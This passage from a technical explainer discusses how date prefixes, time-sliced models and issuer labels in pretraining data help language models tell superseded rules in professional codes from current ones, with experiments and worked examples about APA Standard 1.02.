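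Masking keeps later rules out of answers about the past, but superseded rules can still get into answers about the present. In an invented example, three experts trained on text from 2005–2008, 2009–2012 and 2013–2016 give the 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.30. A question about 2007 goes only to the first expert, and the answer is very likely right. A question about 2016 can use all three, and weighting them equally gives the old wording a probability of 0.65, although it lapsed in 2010. Using only the latest expert lowers this to 0.30.

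The slices are also coarse. In this example, questions about April and July 2010 go to the same experts, even though the wording in force changed on June 1. A curator could start a new slice on that day, but other issuers' codes will have changed on other days, and each additional slice leaves less text for each expert.

To test TiMoE, Faro and colleagues assembled TSQA, a set of 10,063 multiple-choice questions about changing facts. They labelled every wrong option as past, future or irrelevant, so the results show which way a model errs. The two versions with a router did about 3% better than open models with 3 billion parameters, which is close to the combined size of TiMoE's six experts (nearly 2.9 billion). The open models also had to infer the date from the question's wording, whereas TiMoE received it as a separate setting that controlled the mask.

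The size of the reduction in errors is less clear. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 15% in answers that draw on the future, while the conclusion reports roughly 15% for all answers from the wrong time. The discussion of results instead emphasises a drop in past and irrelevant answers. The distinction matters for codes because a past error presents a withdrawn rule as current, while a future error applies a new rule to old conduct.

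Splitting the data also lowered scores on general tests. The best version of TiMoE averaged 49.6% across eight of them, compared with 52.5% for a single model that had the same design as one expert but was trained on all the text. Each expert was trained on 9 to 25 billion tokens, while the single model had 100 billion available, so a shortage of data probably explains much of the difference.

### Whether larger models close the gap

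Other researchers train each model on text from before a cutoff date instead of text from one short period. Economists want such models for testing forecasts, because predicting a share price is not a fair test if the model's training data includes the outcome.

For DatedGPT, Yan and colleagues trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, which took around 2,000 GPU hours. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, the 2024 model averaged 42.7% on seven tests, compared with 41.1% for SmolLM-1.7B, the best similar-sized model in their comparison.

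That lead depends on a single instruction-following test, on which the 2024 model scored 35.3% and SmolLM 15.5%. Without it, DatedGPT averages 43.9% and SmolLM, which was trained on trillions of tokens, averages 45.4%. Yan and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model without a cutoff, so their results do not measure how much the date limit reduces accuracy.

Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens and monthly checkpoints from 2013 to 2024. These approached the performance of Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B on tests of common sense and language understanding, but trailed on several tasks. Scale appears to narrow the gap, but it is again uncertain how much of the rest comes from the cutoff, because the comparison models also differ in their data and training methods.

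Instruction tuning can expose a model to information from after its pretraining cutoff. Yan and colleagues used a larger language model to find time-sensitive examples in three general instruction datasets, and removed between 19% and 39% of each. A curator building a 2009 model of professional ethics would need a similar filter, since one modern example about torture and Standard 1.02 could introduce the amended rule.

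A date cutoff excludes later versions of a code but not earlier ones. A model trained only on text crawled before February 2010 cannot have learned the wording adopted in 2010, but it may well have learned both the 1992 and 2002 wordings, in which case the problem of averaging between them returns. The cutoff also depends on accurate dates, so adding books or articles with wrong publication years would break the guarantee that later wording is excluded.

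### Moral views in models of historical text

All these experiments tested factual knowledge or general ability. A curator might also wonder whether a model trained on text from an earlier period adopts that period's values, since commentary on a code contains moral attitudes as well as rules.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build models that represent the values of each century from the 13th to the 21st. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, speeches and legal texts, and continued training the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on each century's texts separately. They then tuned the resulting 18 models on conversations chosen to be free of moral preferences and references to any period.

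To measure moral views, the researchers used 5,104 questions covering 19 dimensions, such as willingness to deceive, loyalty to a group, respect for authority and views on where the universe came from. One question asks whether a student who missed an assignment should accept the situation or invent a family tragedy and ask to repeat it. A model's score on a dimension depends on how likely it is to choose the corresponding answers across several phrasings.

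The texts changed over time in plausible ways. Religious content peaked in the 16th century, during the Reformation, and dropped steeply after the 17th. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations suggest the models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

Several features of the design could explain this. Llama 3 had already trained on modern text, and further training on a century of pages may not displace what it learned. Faro and colleagues give the same reason for training their experts from scratch. Qiu and colleagues also had a modern language model clean the documents and modernize older English, which may have blurred period attitudes. Legal texts make up nearly 70% of the characters in the collection, so a difference between two centuries could partly reflect a different mix of documents.

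A model trained from scratch on old text avoids the first problem. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Willison (2026), also titled *Introducing talkie*, notes that all of this text is out of copyright in the United States, so the model's makers could publish the training set.

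Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This supports the claim that the training text stops at the cutoff, but it doesn't measure the model's moral views. The Boing Boing writer compared the model to a well-read gentleman of the imperial era who is "full of bad ideas". That comparison is consistent with the idea that a model picks up values from its training text, but it is one person's impression.

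The chat version of talkie is more relevant here because it was trained partly on normative text. According to Hugging Face's *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, its instruction data came from etiquette manuals, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and poetry collections. Its developers then trained it further, using another language model to judge its answers. If that model was modern, its judgments may have made the answers less typical of 1930, so anyone studying the moral views talkie expresses should test the base version too.

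So far, there is much less evidence that training in date order or by separate periods works for values than for facts. A developer who orders a whole corpus by date so that the model learns current rules might also shift its general moral outlook towards that of the last few years of the web. Fabre and colleagues did not test for this.

### What suits a curator of codes

Reordering an entire corpus for a few hundred codes would be hard to justify. If the developer is building one general model, the curator can leave the main data shuffled, with old versions at the weights already chosen for them, and place the versions in force in the cooldown, along with accounts of what changed. The replay experiment suggests that text at this stage has a large influence, though none of these studies tested this with codes.

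Training should follow the effective dates in the register, not the crawl dates. Fabre and colleagues could rely on crawl dates because new pages about a team usually name its new coach, but new crawls of a code still collect old copies. If the final year of crawls contains 30 copies of the 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 and 10 of the 2010 wording, a model trained in crawl order finishes on the same three-to-one mixture that caused the problem in shuffled data. Ordering by effective date moves the 30 old copies to an earlier stage.

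Date order is a more natural choice for a developer who already updates a model every few months. If the APA adopts its draft code, the next update can include it, and replaying older data can preserve the rest of what the model has learned. But the replayed data need their own status weights, because they come from snapshots in which the newly lapsed code still counted as current. Replaying them unchanged would teach the model the old code again.

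Separate models suit historical work in which later text would bias the answer. For example, a model with a 2008 cutoff could help a researcher estimate how psychologists that year were likely to read the permission in Standard 1.02, before the amendment and the commentary that followed it. Comparing it with a 2012 model might show how the discussion changed. Twelve yearly models on the scale of DatedGPT would take about 24,000 GPU-hours to train, and their general ability would be well below that of current assistants.

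Separate models for each period are a poor fit for an assistant that answers the public. The system has to work out which date a question concerns before it can choose a model, and many users don't give one. A model whose training data ends in 2008 also cannot give the date when the APA removed the permission to follow the law.

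## Adding the date to each document

A single model can distinguish several periods if the curator starts each document with its date, such as "year: 2018". The training program treats the date as part of the text. Training one model on all the data also avoids having a dozen smaller models each learn the knowledge that stays the same from year to year.

### From P(text) to P(text | date)

Without prefixes, a model estimates *P*(text), the probability of a passage across the whole corpus. This is a weighted average over the dates *d* in the corpus:

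*P*(text) = Σ *P*(*d*) × *P*(text | *d*)

Here *P*(*d*) is the share of documents with date *d*, and *P*(text | *d*) is the probability of the passage among those documents. The invented corpus has 300 copies of the 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 and 100 of the 2010 wording. If all the old copies are dated before June 2010 and all the new ones later, the old wording's probability of 0.75 is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0. A model given the dates can learn the 1 and the 0 separately. The loss at the first word where the two wordings differ then falls from about 225 to nearly zero, and the model's prediction no longer depends on the number of old copies.

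Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, derive a general formula for this saving:

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = *I*(value; year | fact)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the year reduces uncertainty about the value (here, the wording) when the fact or rule is already known. In the example it is 225 / 400 ≈ 0.56 nats per copy, or 0.81 bits. If every copy carried the same crawl year, the mutual information would be zero, and training would not teach the model to use the prefix.

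The model uses the date prefix largely through attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the position where the model is predicting the next one. They can therefore bring the year from the prefix to the point after "psychologists" where the wordings diverge. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found heads in several existing models that respond to phrases like "In 2004". Disabling these heads damaged the models' recall of time-specific facts but not their other abilities. Models can evidently learn to use dates that appear in ordinary text, and a prefix supplies a date where the text has none.

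### The original experiment

In a 2021 study, published in a journal in 2022, Dhingra and colleagues named the problem of averaging and proposed date prefixes as a remedy. They tested whether the prefixes help a model remember which fact belongs to which year. According to *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a 2019 text generator called CTRL had already used labels that included dates, but to steer its output.

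They started from published versions of T5, a family of Google models that learn by filling in blanks, and trained them for 300,000 further steps on news from 2010 to 2018. They had sampled a million articles from each year and taken the dates from the articles' web addresses or page code. The training program split the articles into sentences and blanked out a name or date for the model to restore. Dhingra and colleagues compared three set-ups:

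- **Uniform:** one model trained on all nine years in shuffled order, with no dates.
- **Yearly:** nine models, each trained on one year. A question goes to the model for its year, or to the nearest one.
- **Temporal:** one model trained on the same data as Uniform, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each sentence.

To test them, the researchers built TempLAMA from Wikidata, with 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries covering 2010 to 2020. The queries cover nine kinds of fact that change over time, such as a person's employer or a country's head of government. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The researchers trained the models on a few TempLAMA queries to teach them the format, but none of the people or organisations in those queries appeared in the test, so the models had to get the facts from the news or from T5's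 original training.

The table gives F1 scores, which award partial credit when an answer shares some words with the right one. The news columns show how well the models filled blanks in articles held out from training.

| Set-up | Parameters | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no dates) | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
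| Yearly (nine models) | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Temporal (date prefix) | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

On TempLAMA, date prefixes raised the score by 1.5 points for years in the training data and by 2.4 points for later years. The yearly models did best on news from their own years but did worse than the undated model on later news.

The gains are a few points, and part of them may come from how the models were tested. The Uniform model apparently received no year with the queries, so its input didn't show which year was meant when the answer changed over time. For a 2011 query about who headed the British government, it answered Theresa May, while the Temporal model answered David Cameron. A curator would want to know how much better the Temporal model is than an undated model that also gets the year in the question. Dhingra and colleagues did add the year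 to the undated model's queries when they studied its confidence, but the table doesn't seem to include scores from such a run.

No model correctly predicted any TempLAMA fact that changed after the training period. The Temporal model scored higher on 2019 and 2020 because it more often correctly predicted facts that had not changed. A date label can only help a model choose between versions it has seen in training, so a model trained on text up to 2009 would still produce the old permission in Standard 1.02 after the prefix "year: 2011".

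The Temporal model's confidence was somewhat more sensible. Dhingra and colleagues took facts it predicted correctly for 2018 and repeated the queries with later years. Its confidence dropped faster for facts that had already changed during the decade than for facts that had not. A similar effect would be useful for a code that its issuer amends often, because the model's confidence in the wording it was trained on would fall over time.

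### Model size, time span and updating

Larger models benefited more from date prefixes. In TempLAMA scores averaged over 2010 to 2020, the 110-million-parameter model went from 20.7 without dates to 20.5 with them. The 737-million-parameter model improved from 26.6 to 28.2, and the 11-billion-parameter model from 28.4 to 30.5.

Extending the training data back to 2004 reduced the benefit of adding dates. The gap between the dated and undated models narrowed from 1.5 points to 1.3 on news from 2010 to 2018, and from 1.7 to 1.4 on news from 2019 and 2020. Dhingra and colleagues suggest that a longer period gives the dated model more facts to memorise, and so calls for a larger model. A few dozen old editions of professional codes, though, would add little to what a large model already stores.

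The undated model did relatively well on facts that held for many years and poorly on those that held for less than five. The 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 applied for seven years, and its successor has applied for sixteen. Dates may still help with rules that last this long, because old copies of a code stay online and the conflict in the training text lasts much longer than the old rule did.

The most practical result is that dated models can be updated with less forgetting. Dhingra and colleagues took models trained on news from 2010–2018 and continued training them on a mixture of old news and news from 2019. The undated model improved on 2019 but got worse on the earlier years at every mixture they tried. The dated Temporal model lost very little as long as new articles made up no more than about 60% of the mixture. With half new and half old, after 10,000 further steps it matched a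 dated model retrained for 300,000 steps on all the years. Because the new facts have a new date attached, learning them interferes less with the old ones.

If this holds for codes, a developer could add a new edition without erasing the previous one. The replayed data would need correct date prefixes too, because an unlabelled copy of the old edition would still compete with the new one.

### Later models with dates

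Several groups soon tried similar methods, mostly on small models that fill in blanks rather than write answers. In *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2021) introduced TempoBERT, a 110-million-parameter version of Google's BERT. They put a special token for its time period before each text and sometimes blanked out the token, so the model also learned to infer the date from the words.

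TempoBERT was good at detecting changes in word meaning. On posts from a forum for Liverpool football supporters, its scores correlated at 0.64 with members' judgements of which words had changed, against 0.49 for the best earlier method. It was less good at dating text. It assigned New York Times sentences to the right decade out of four 52.7% of the time, and to the right year out of forty 9.2% of the time. Rosin and colleagues did not test factual questions, so their results support the claim that a model can connect language with dates, but not that it can recall which statement was true when.

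*BiTimeBERT* (2022) trained on news with two kinds of date, the day an article appeared and the dates mentioned in it. *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (Wang, Jatowt and Cai, 2024) introduces its successor, BiTimeBERT 2.0, whose training also hides words such as "before" and "during" and swaps people's names to teach the model which people belong to which period. Wang and colleagues dropped sentences with no temporal information, which cut training from 80 GPU-hours to 38. Both models learn to predict the publication date from the text, so their results don't show the effect of adding a date as a prefix. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) lists further variants, including one that feeds the date directly into the attention calculation.

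In *Keeping in Time*, Ninalga (2023) used date prefixes to train a model that classifies tweets as positive or negative. Sentiment is closer to opinion than to fact, but the effect was tiny in the example he gives. For a tweet about enjoying being single, the output was 0.503 with the year 2013, 0.510 with 2018 and 0.495 with 2023. The label changed to negative for 2023 because the output fell below the threshold of 0.5. Ninalga did not train a comparison model without prefixes.

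Zhao and Zhu ran the closest recent test on generative models. They trained models with 110 to 682 million parameters from scratch on invented biographies, in which people change employer about ten times between 2000 and 2024. Only some records began with a phrase such as "In 2010." They also varied whether the records came in shuffled or date order.

The models trained on shuffled, dated records learned to answer questions about any year, while those trained on dated records in date order answered well only about the period they had just seen. When records arrive in order, two consecutive records of the same person list the same employer about 99% of the time, so the model can predict the employer without using the year. Knowing the year saved at most 0.01 bits per record in a stretch of ordered training data, compared with 0.69 bits in a shuffled stretch.

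A curator who combines date order with date prefixes may find that the model doesn't learn to use the prefixes, because the ordering can make them redundant. One of Zhao and Zhu's remedies was to shuffle the older records and put only the most recent years in order. The model then did well both on dated questions about the past and on undated questions about the present. For codes, this suggests mixing dated copies of all versions throughout the main training data, whether or not the current versions also appear at the end.

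Zhao and Zhu repeated the experiment with software, using version numbers instead of years. A record began "For v8" and then gave details such as a program's web address in that version. Small models trained with older versions shuffled and recent ones in order answered 98–99% of questions about the latest version correctly and kept their knowledge of earlier ones. Numbered releases resemble editions of a code of rules, but the records were invented, short and correctly labelled, unlike the web pages a curator will have.

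There has been little replication at the scale of current models. The largest model in the original study had 11 billion parameters, but its developers had pretrained it without dates and added them afterwards. Zhao and Zhu continued training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on data that included dated records, but they compared orderings of the records and did not isolate the effect of the dates. Developers of other recent generative models built around dates, such as Yan and colleagues and Faro and colleagues, divided the data by period and used no prefixes. No published study appears to have compared generative models with several billion parameters pretrained on ordinary web text with and without date prefixes, though commercial developers may have done so privately.

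### Which date to show

Dhingra and colleagues define the date in the prefix as either the time of writing or a time at which the statement is valid. These two dates are usually close together for news, but they can be decades apart for copies of a code. The table lists five possible dates for the Palo Alto copy of the 2002 wording and the Alaska copy of the 2010 wording. The records for both copies appeared earlier, and their crawl dates are invented.

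| Date in the prefix | 2002 wording | 2010 wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl date | "year: 2026" | "year: 2026" | The wordings have the same label |
| Date of the copy | "year: 2013" | "year: 2017" | The old permission appears to apply in 2013 |
| Adoption date | "year: 2002" | "year: 2010" | The old wording was not yet in force in 2002 |
| Effective date | "year: 2003" | "year: 2010" | The years in between have no copies |
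| A year drawn from the period in force | "year: 2007" | "year: 2019" | The curator needs a reliable end date |

Even a few wrong dates weaken the method. If 60 of the 300 old copies have upload dates after 2010, documents labelled 2011 or later include 60 old copies and 100 new ones, and the model gives the old wording a probability of 37.5% for those years. If all the copies have the same crawl year, the probability goes back to 75%.

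The method in the last row of the table probably suits codes best. Each time the training program uses a copy, it picks a year at random from those in which the wording applied. TempLAMA similarly uses a separate query for every year in which a fact held. This method would spread the 300 old copies over seven years, about 43 per year, and the 100 new ones over sixteen, about six per year. The model would see far more old copies overall, but for nearly every year it would see only one wording.

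A curator could also show the whole period a rule was in force, as in "in force: June 2003 to May 2010". The end date helps the model answer questions about the rule's history, but a user asking about 2007 is unlikely to supply both dates, so the label seen in training would not match the question. Using the range on some copies and a single year on others would cover both questions about the rule's history and questions that mention only one year.

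Commentary has only a date of writing. Since that means something different from a period in force, the prefixes should name the two differently:

- Code, old wording: "in force: 2007"
- Code, current wording: "in force: 2019"
- Article on either wording: "written: 2009"

The prefix can also name the issuer and the kind of source.

### Year, month or day

Dhingra and colleagues used whole years and left finer divisions to later work. A year is too coarse for a rule that changes partway through one. Standard 1.02 changed on June 1, 2010, so "in force: 2010" would be correct for both the old and new versions.

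Full dates can distinguish the wordings of a rule that changed partway through a year, but they leave few copies for each date. June 1, 2010 to October 7, 2026 is almost 6,000 days, so 100 copies would leave most days without an example. The model would have to learn that nearby dates usually have the same wording. Putting the year first, as in "2010-07-15", makes this easier because many dates then begin the same way. A simpler compromise is to give only the year in most cases and add the month in years when a rule changed.

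There is no direct evidence on which date precision works best. Wang and colleagues argue that years and decades are too coarse for tasks that need months. Fan and colleagues tested a related question by pretraining 1.5-billion-parameter models with labels for each document's educational quality. Labels with three levels did not improve the average score on nine general tests (46.6% with them, 46.7% without), but labels at least ten times finer raised it to 47.3%. They did not test dates, so this result may not apply to date precision.

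The date should probably be added as ordinary text, not as a separate number. Ninalga describes a comparison by Cao and Wang in which a model given the date as a text prefix generated more time-sensitive facts correctly, while one given it as a numerical vector responded less to the date. Text also works with an existing model without changing its design.

### How many documents to leave undated

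Many users will ask about a rule without mentioning a date, so curators usually leave the date prefix off some documents so that the model also trains on text without one. Fan and colleagues removed the prefix from a random 10% of documents in all their runs. Zhao and Zhu tried adding it to all of the records, half of them, and none.

The table shows how many steps their shuffled models typically needed to replace a fact with a new one.

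| Model size (parameters) | No dates | Half dated | All dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 88 | 75 | 73 |
| 350 million | 116 | 94 | 90 |
| 682 million | 118 | 100 | 87.5 |

Adding dates made updating the models more efficient, as Dhingra and colleagues had found, and adding them to only half the records gave most of the benefit in the two smaller models. The comparison is not exact, because the share of new facts with dates also varied between all, half and none. It also measures how efficiently the models update, but a curator would care more about how accurately they answer dated and undated questions.

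If the curator removes date labels at random, the model goes back to averaging the old and new versions when no date is given. Removing the prefix from 10% of the copies of Standard 1.02, for example, leaves 30 old copies and 10 new ones unlabelled, so the model still answers an undated question with the old wording three times in four. A better rule is to keep the prefix on every superseded copy and remove it only from copies of the current version. With 20 unlabelled new copies and no unlabelled old ones, the model learns the current wording as the default.

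Many documents whose date the curator could not find will be old, so they should have an explicit prefix such as "date: unknown" to keep them from counting as examples of the default. Nobody appears to have tested this scheme. It also commits the model to a default that will become outdated at the next amendment, when a developer would have to update it.

### Whether to compute loss on the prefix

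The training program can ask the model to predict the prefix as well as the text, or it can leave the prefix out of the loss. The total loss for a labelled document splits into two parts:

−ln *P*(date, text) = −ln *P*(date) − ln *P*(text | date)

The model learns which wording belongs to which year from the loss on the text given the date. When the date prefix comes first, the loss on the prefix itself teaches the model only how common each year is in the corpus, because a generative model reads the date before the text. Fan and colleagues leave labels at the start out of the loss, while Zhao and Zhu include them. The choice makes little difference when the prefix is five or six tokens and the document is several thousand. Leaving the prefix out is a sensible default, since there is little point in training the model to produce dates unprompted.

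Predicting the date is more useful when the model can base its prediction on the text. TempoBERT reads in both directions, so it could learn to do this even with the date label at the start. When Rosin and colleagues never masked the date during training, the model identified a sentence's decade 32.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Masking the date as often as any other word raised accuracy to 49.5%, and masking it much more often raised it to 52.7%.

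A generative model would need the date at the end of the document to learn the same skill. Fan and colleagues put other labels there and included them in the loss, and detailed topic labels raised the average test score from 46.7% to 47.3%. An appended date might help a model recognise that a pasted rule is old, but it does not replace a prefix because the model cannot use it when predicting the words before it.

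Long documents need the prefix more than once, because training programs cut text into sequences of fixed length. Fan and colleagues used sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a code of 20,000 tokens would be split into five. They repeat the label on every sequence, since otherwise only the first would be dated. The prefix may also have to change within a document if its provisions date from different years. Most provisions in the APA's 2010 edition, for instance, date from 2002. A single prefix is still correct for the whole edition if it gives a year in which all of it was in force.

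### Dated text that quotes older text

A correct date can still attach the wrong rule to a year. Suppose that an article from May 2024 recounts the interrogation dispute and contains this passage:

"written: 2024-05. Standard 1.02 told psychologists that they 'may adhere to the requirements of the law'."

Even if every document's date prefix is correct, training on a 2024 article that quotes the 2002 wording of a code raises the probability of that wording after the label 2024. For example, if the documents from 2024 included 20 copies of the current code and 60 articles quoting the old wording, 20 of which also quoted the new wording, the old wording would make up 60 of the 100 occurrences.

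The harm depends on the words around the quotation. A phrase such as "until 2010, the standard said" gives the model a second clue that the rule is old, though Mayne and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on that clue. The model gets no clue from an article that says "Standard 1.02 states" and then quotes the wrong edition.

Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that an article's publication date may not match the time of the events it describes. In their news data, about 3.9% of sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% mentioned the year of publication, so only about 1.8% mentioned only other years. The proportion is likely to be much higher in commentary on an amended code, because explaining the change means describing the earlier rule.

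Wang and colleagues distinguish a document's timestamp (when it was written) from its content time (the period it is about). A curator could show both in the prefix, as in "written: 2024-05; about: 2003 to 2010". This is easy to add if the register already links the article to a version. It works less well when an article compares two wordings, because one prefix cannot show which passage belongs to which period.

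Marking the quotation itself is more exact. A program can search for the phrases that identify each version and insert a note just before the match:

"written: 2024-05. Standard 1.02 told psychologists that they [in force: 2007] 'may adhere to the requirements of the law'."

The note has the same form as the prefix on copies of the code, so the quotation now helps the model link the old wording to its own period. But the notes interrupt the author's sentence, and a model trained on many of them might insert similar notes in its answers. Leaving the notes out of the training loss should reduce that risk.

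A third option is to set the loss weight for quoted rules to zero, rather than just lowering it as suggested earlier. This is safer when a program has found a quotation but cannot tell which version it comes from. However, it discards some evidence about the past, which matters if few dated copies of the old version survive.

Phrase matching alone does not catch paraphrases. A 2024 guide that tells psychologists to follow the law if a conflict cannot be resolved repeats the withdrawn rule under a current date, but contains none of its distinctive wording. Finding such passages would require human readers or a language model to compare each piece of advice with the register, and the model might confuse the withdrawn rule with the current one.

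## Adding the issuer and the type of source

A date prefix cannot distinguish two documents from the same year. The 2010 wording of Standard 1.02 was in force throughout 2012, but a blog post from that year could still repeat the old permission as if it applied. A copy of the code and the post would both correctly carry the prefix "year: 2012", so the model would mix the two wordings.

This is averaging again, but over sources instead of years. If *s* is a document's source, then

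*P*(text | date) = Σ *P*(*s* | date) × *P*(text | date, *s*)

When the prefix also gives the source, the model can learn that the old wording is absent from the association's 2012 code but common in the blog posts.

Labeling codes "in force" and commentary "written" already separates these two kinds of text, but it doesn't show whose code is in force. The psychologists' and psychiatrists' codes have conflicting rules on relationships with former clients, and both could carry the prefix "in force: 2019". Adding the issuer's full name would distinguish them, but adding only the initials would not, because both associations use APA.

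A curator can build the labels from the metadata record. They might look like this:

| Document | Label |
|---|---|
| University's copy of the 2002 code | "issuer: American Psychological Association; type: code; in force: 2007" |
| December 2024 draft | "issuer: American Psychological Association; type: draft; written: 2024" |
| Magazine article on the 2002 wording | "publisher: magazine; type: commentary; written: 2009" |
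| Student's notes on the code | "author: student; type: study notes; date: unknown" |

Most of the relevant experiments used web addresses as labels. An address identifies the site that hosts a page, which may not belong to the issuer. The Palo Alto copy of the psychologists' code would have a university's address, and the District of Columbia copy would have a government's. Labelling by address would therefore split copies of the same code across many groups.

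### Web addresses in pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line giving the address of its website. The loss excludes this line because early trials gave slightly worse results when the model was trained to predict it. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without addresses, so that it also works when users don't supply one.

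In the main test, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. MeCo averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of text without addresses. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with a third less data. Gao and colleagues found gains at four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and with three web corpora. They ran each experiment only once, and the effect varied between tests. MeCo scored 5.2 points higher than the ordinary model on one set of science questions but 1.6 points lower on questions about everyday social situations.

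The researchers also compared ways of combining text with and without addresses. The table shows how well the models did when the test questions had no address.

| Training text | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses on everything | 50.3 |
| 90% with addresses and 10% without, mixed together | 56.4 |
| 90% with addresses, then 10% without (MeCo) | 56.7 |

A model trained only on labelled text does badly when the label is missing. Whether the unlabelled text comes at the end of training or throughout seems to matter much less, since a difference of 0.3 points between single runs could be chance.

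An unlabelled cooldown, like removing date prefixes at random, makes the model default to the older wording of a code, which is more common. The effect could be stronger with a cooldown because the unlabelled copies come at the end of training. A curator who uses this method should leave superseded versions out of the cooldown or keep their labels.

To find out why addresses help, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string. The average stayed at 56.7%. Short topic descriptions did almost as well, at 56.6%, but keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2%. The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping related documents, which doesn't require meaningful labels. A curator should give each issuer one consistent label, because three spellings of its name would form three groups. The labels need to be meaningful later, when a user has to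 ask for an issuer by name.

Although the cooldown removed the addresses, the finished model still responded to them. On commonsense questions with no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the trivia site Fact Monster's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address in front also made the model's text less toxic. A curator would want issuer labels to work similarly, so that the same model produces different rules when given different issuers' names.

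Even invented addresses helped. When Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each of the ten tests, the MeCo model's average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model's hardly changed. Responding to invented labels would be a problem with issuers. If a user asked for the rules of a professional board that does not exist, a model might respond to the official-sounding name by making up plausible rules.

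### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, leaving the label off a random 10% of the text. The table gives average scores on nine general tests, with either zero or five worked examples in the prompt.

| Label in training | No examples (%) | Five examples (%) |
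|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Educational quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Address, quality score, topic and format | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Only the full web address helped. When tested with five examples in the prompt, the model trained on addresses matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's advantage, and thought differences in the data, models and testing software might explain why. This disagreement is a reason to treat MeCo's 33% saving as one group's result under particular conditions.

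Combining labels cancelled the benefit of the address. Fan and colleagues' later study found that detailed quality and topic labels also help. But when they again paired the address with a quality score, this time a detailed one, the model learned faster at first and finished at about the level of a model with no labels. A prefix for codes would contain an issuer, a type and a date, so a curator should test the whole prefix rather than assume that the benefits add up.

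The later study also tested parts of the address separately. The average was 46.7% with no label, 46.9% with the address minus the site's name, 47.2% with the site's name alone, and 47.7% with the full address. The site's name, which is the part most like an issuer, gave about half the gain on its own. The rest of an address often summarizes the page, which makes the words that follow easier to predict.

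These tests measure general ability. They don't measure whether a model can tell who issued a rule, so an issuer label could help with that without changing the averages. In a more relevant experiment from the same study, Fan and colleagues trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activations to identify which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. The classifiers did best on models trained with addresses or detailed topic labels. Source labels may therefore help a model recognise who is writing, although telling newspaper writers apart by style is different from telling apart the rules of two professional bodies.

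### Why labels can hurt on short questions

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the URL helped only when the prompt included worked examples. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, based on artificial languages in which they could control what each label revealed.

Higuchi and colleagues generated sequences of symbols with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that expand one symbol into several others. The program built each sequence in five steps and used one of two sets of rules at each step, which gives 32 possible grammars. A label could reveal none, one, three or all five of these choices, and half of the training sequences carried the label. The researchers then gave each model the start of a new sequence without a label and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

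| Choices revealed in training | 5 symbols given (%) | 10 symbols (%) | 25 symbols (%) | 50 symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| Five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

After only five symbols, the models trained with three or five choices nearly always failed. With 25 symbols or more, the labelled models did about as well as the unlabelled one or somewhat better.

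Answering without a label involves two tasks, which Higuchi and colleagues separate in a formula. If *j* is the missing label, then

*P*(answer | question) = Σ *P*(*j* | question) × *P*(answer | question, *j*)

The first factor is a guess at the label, and the second is the answer given that label. Training with labels gives the model practice at answering from a label but less practice at guessing one, because the label is often already there. A long prompt contains enough clues to make the guess easy, so the model benefits from being better at answering. With a short prompt, the harm from a bad guess outweighs that benefit.

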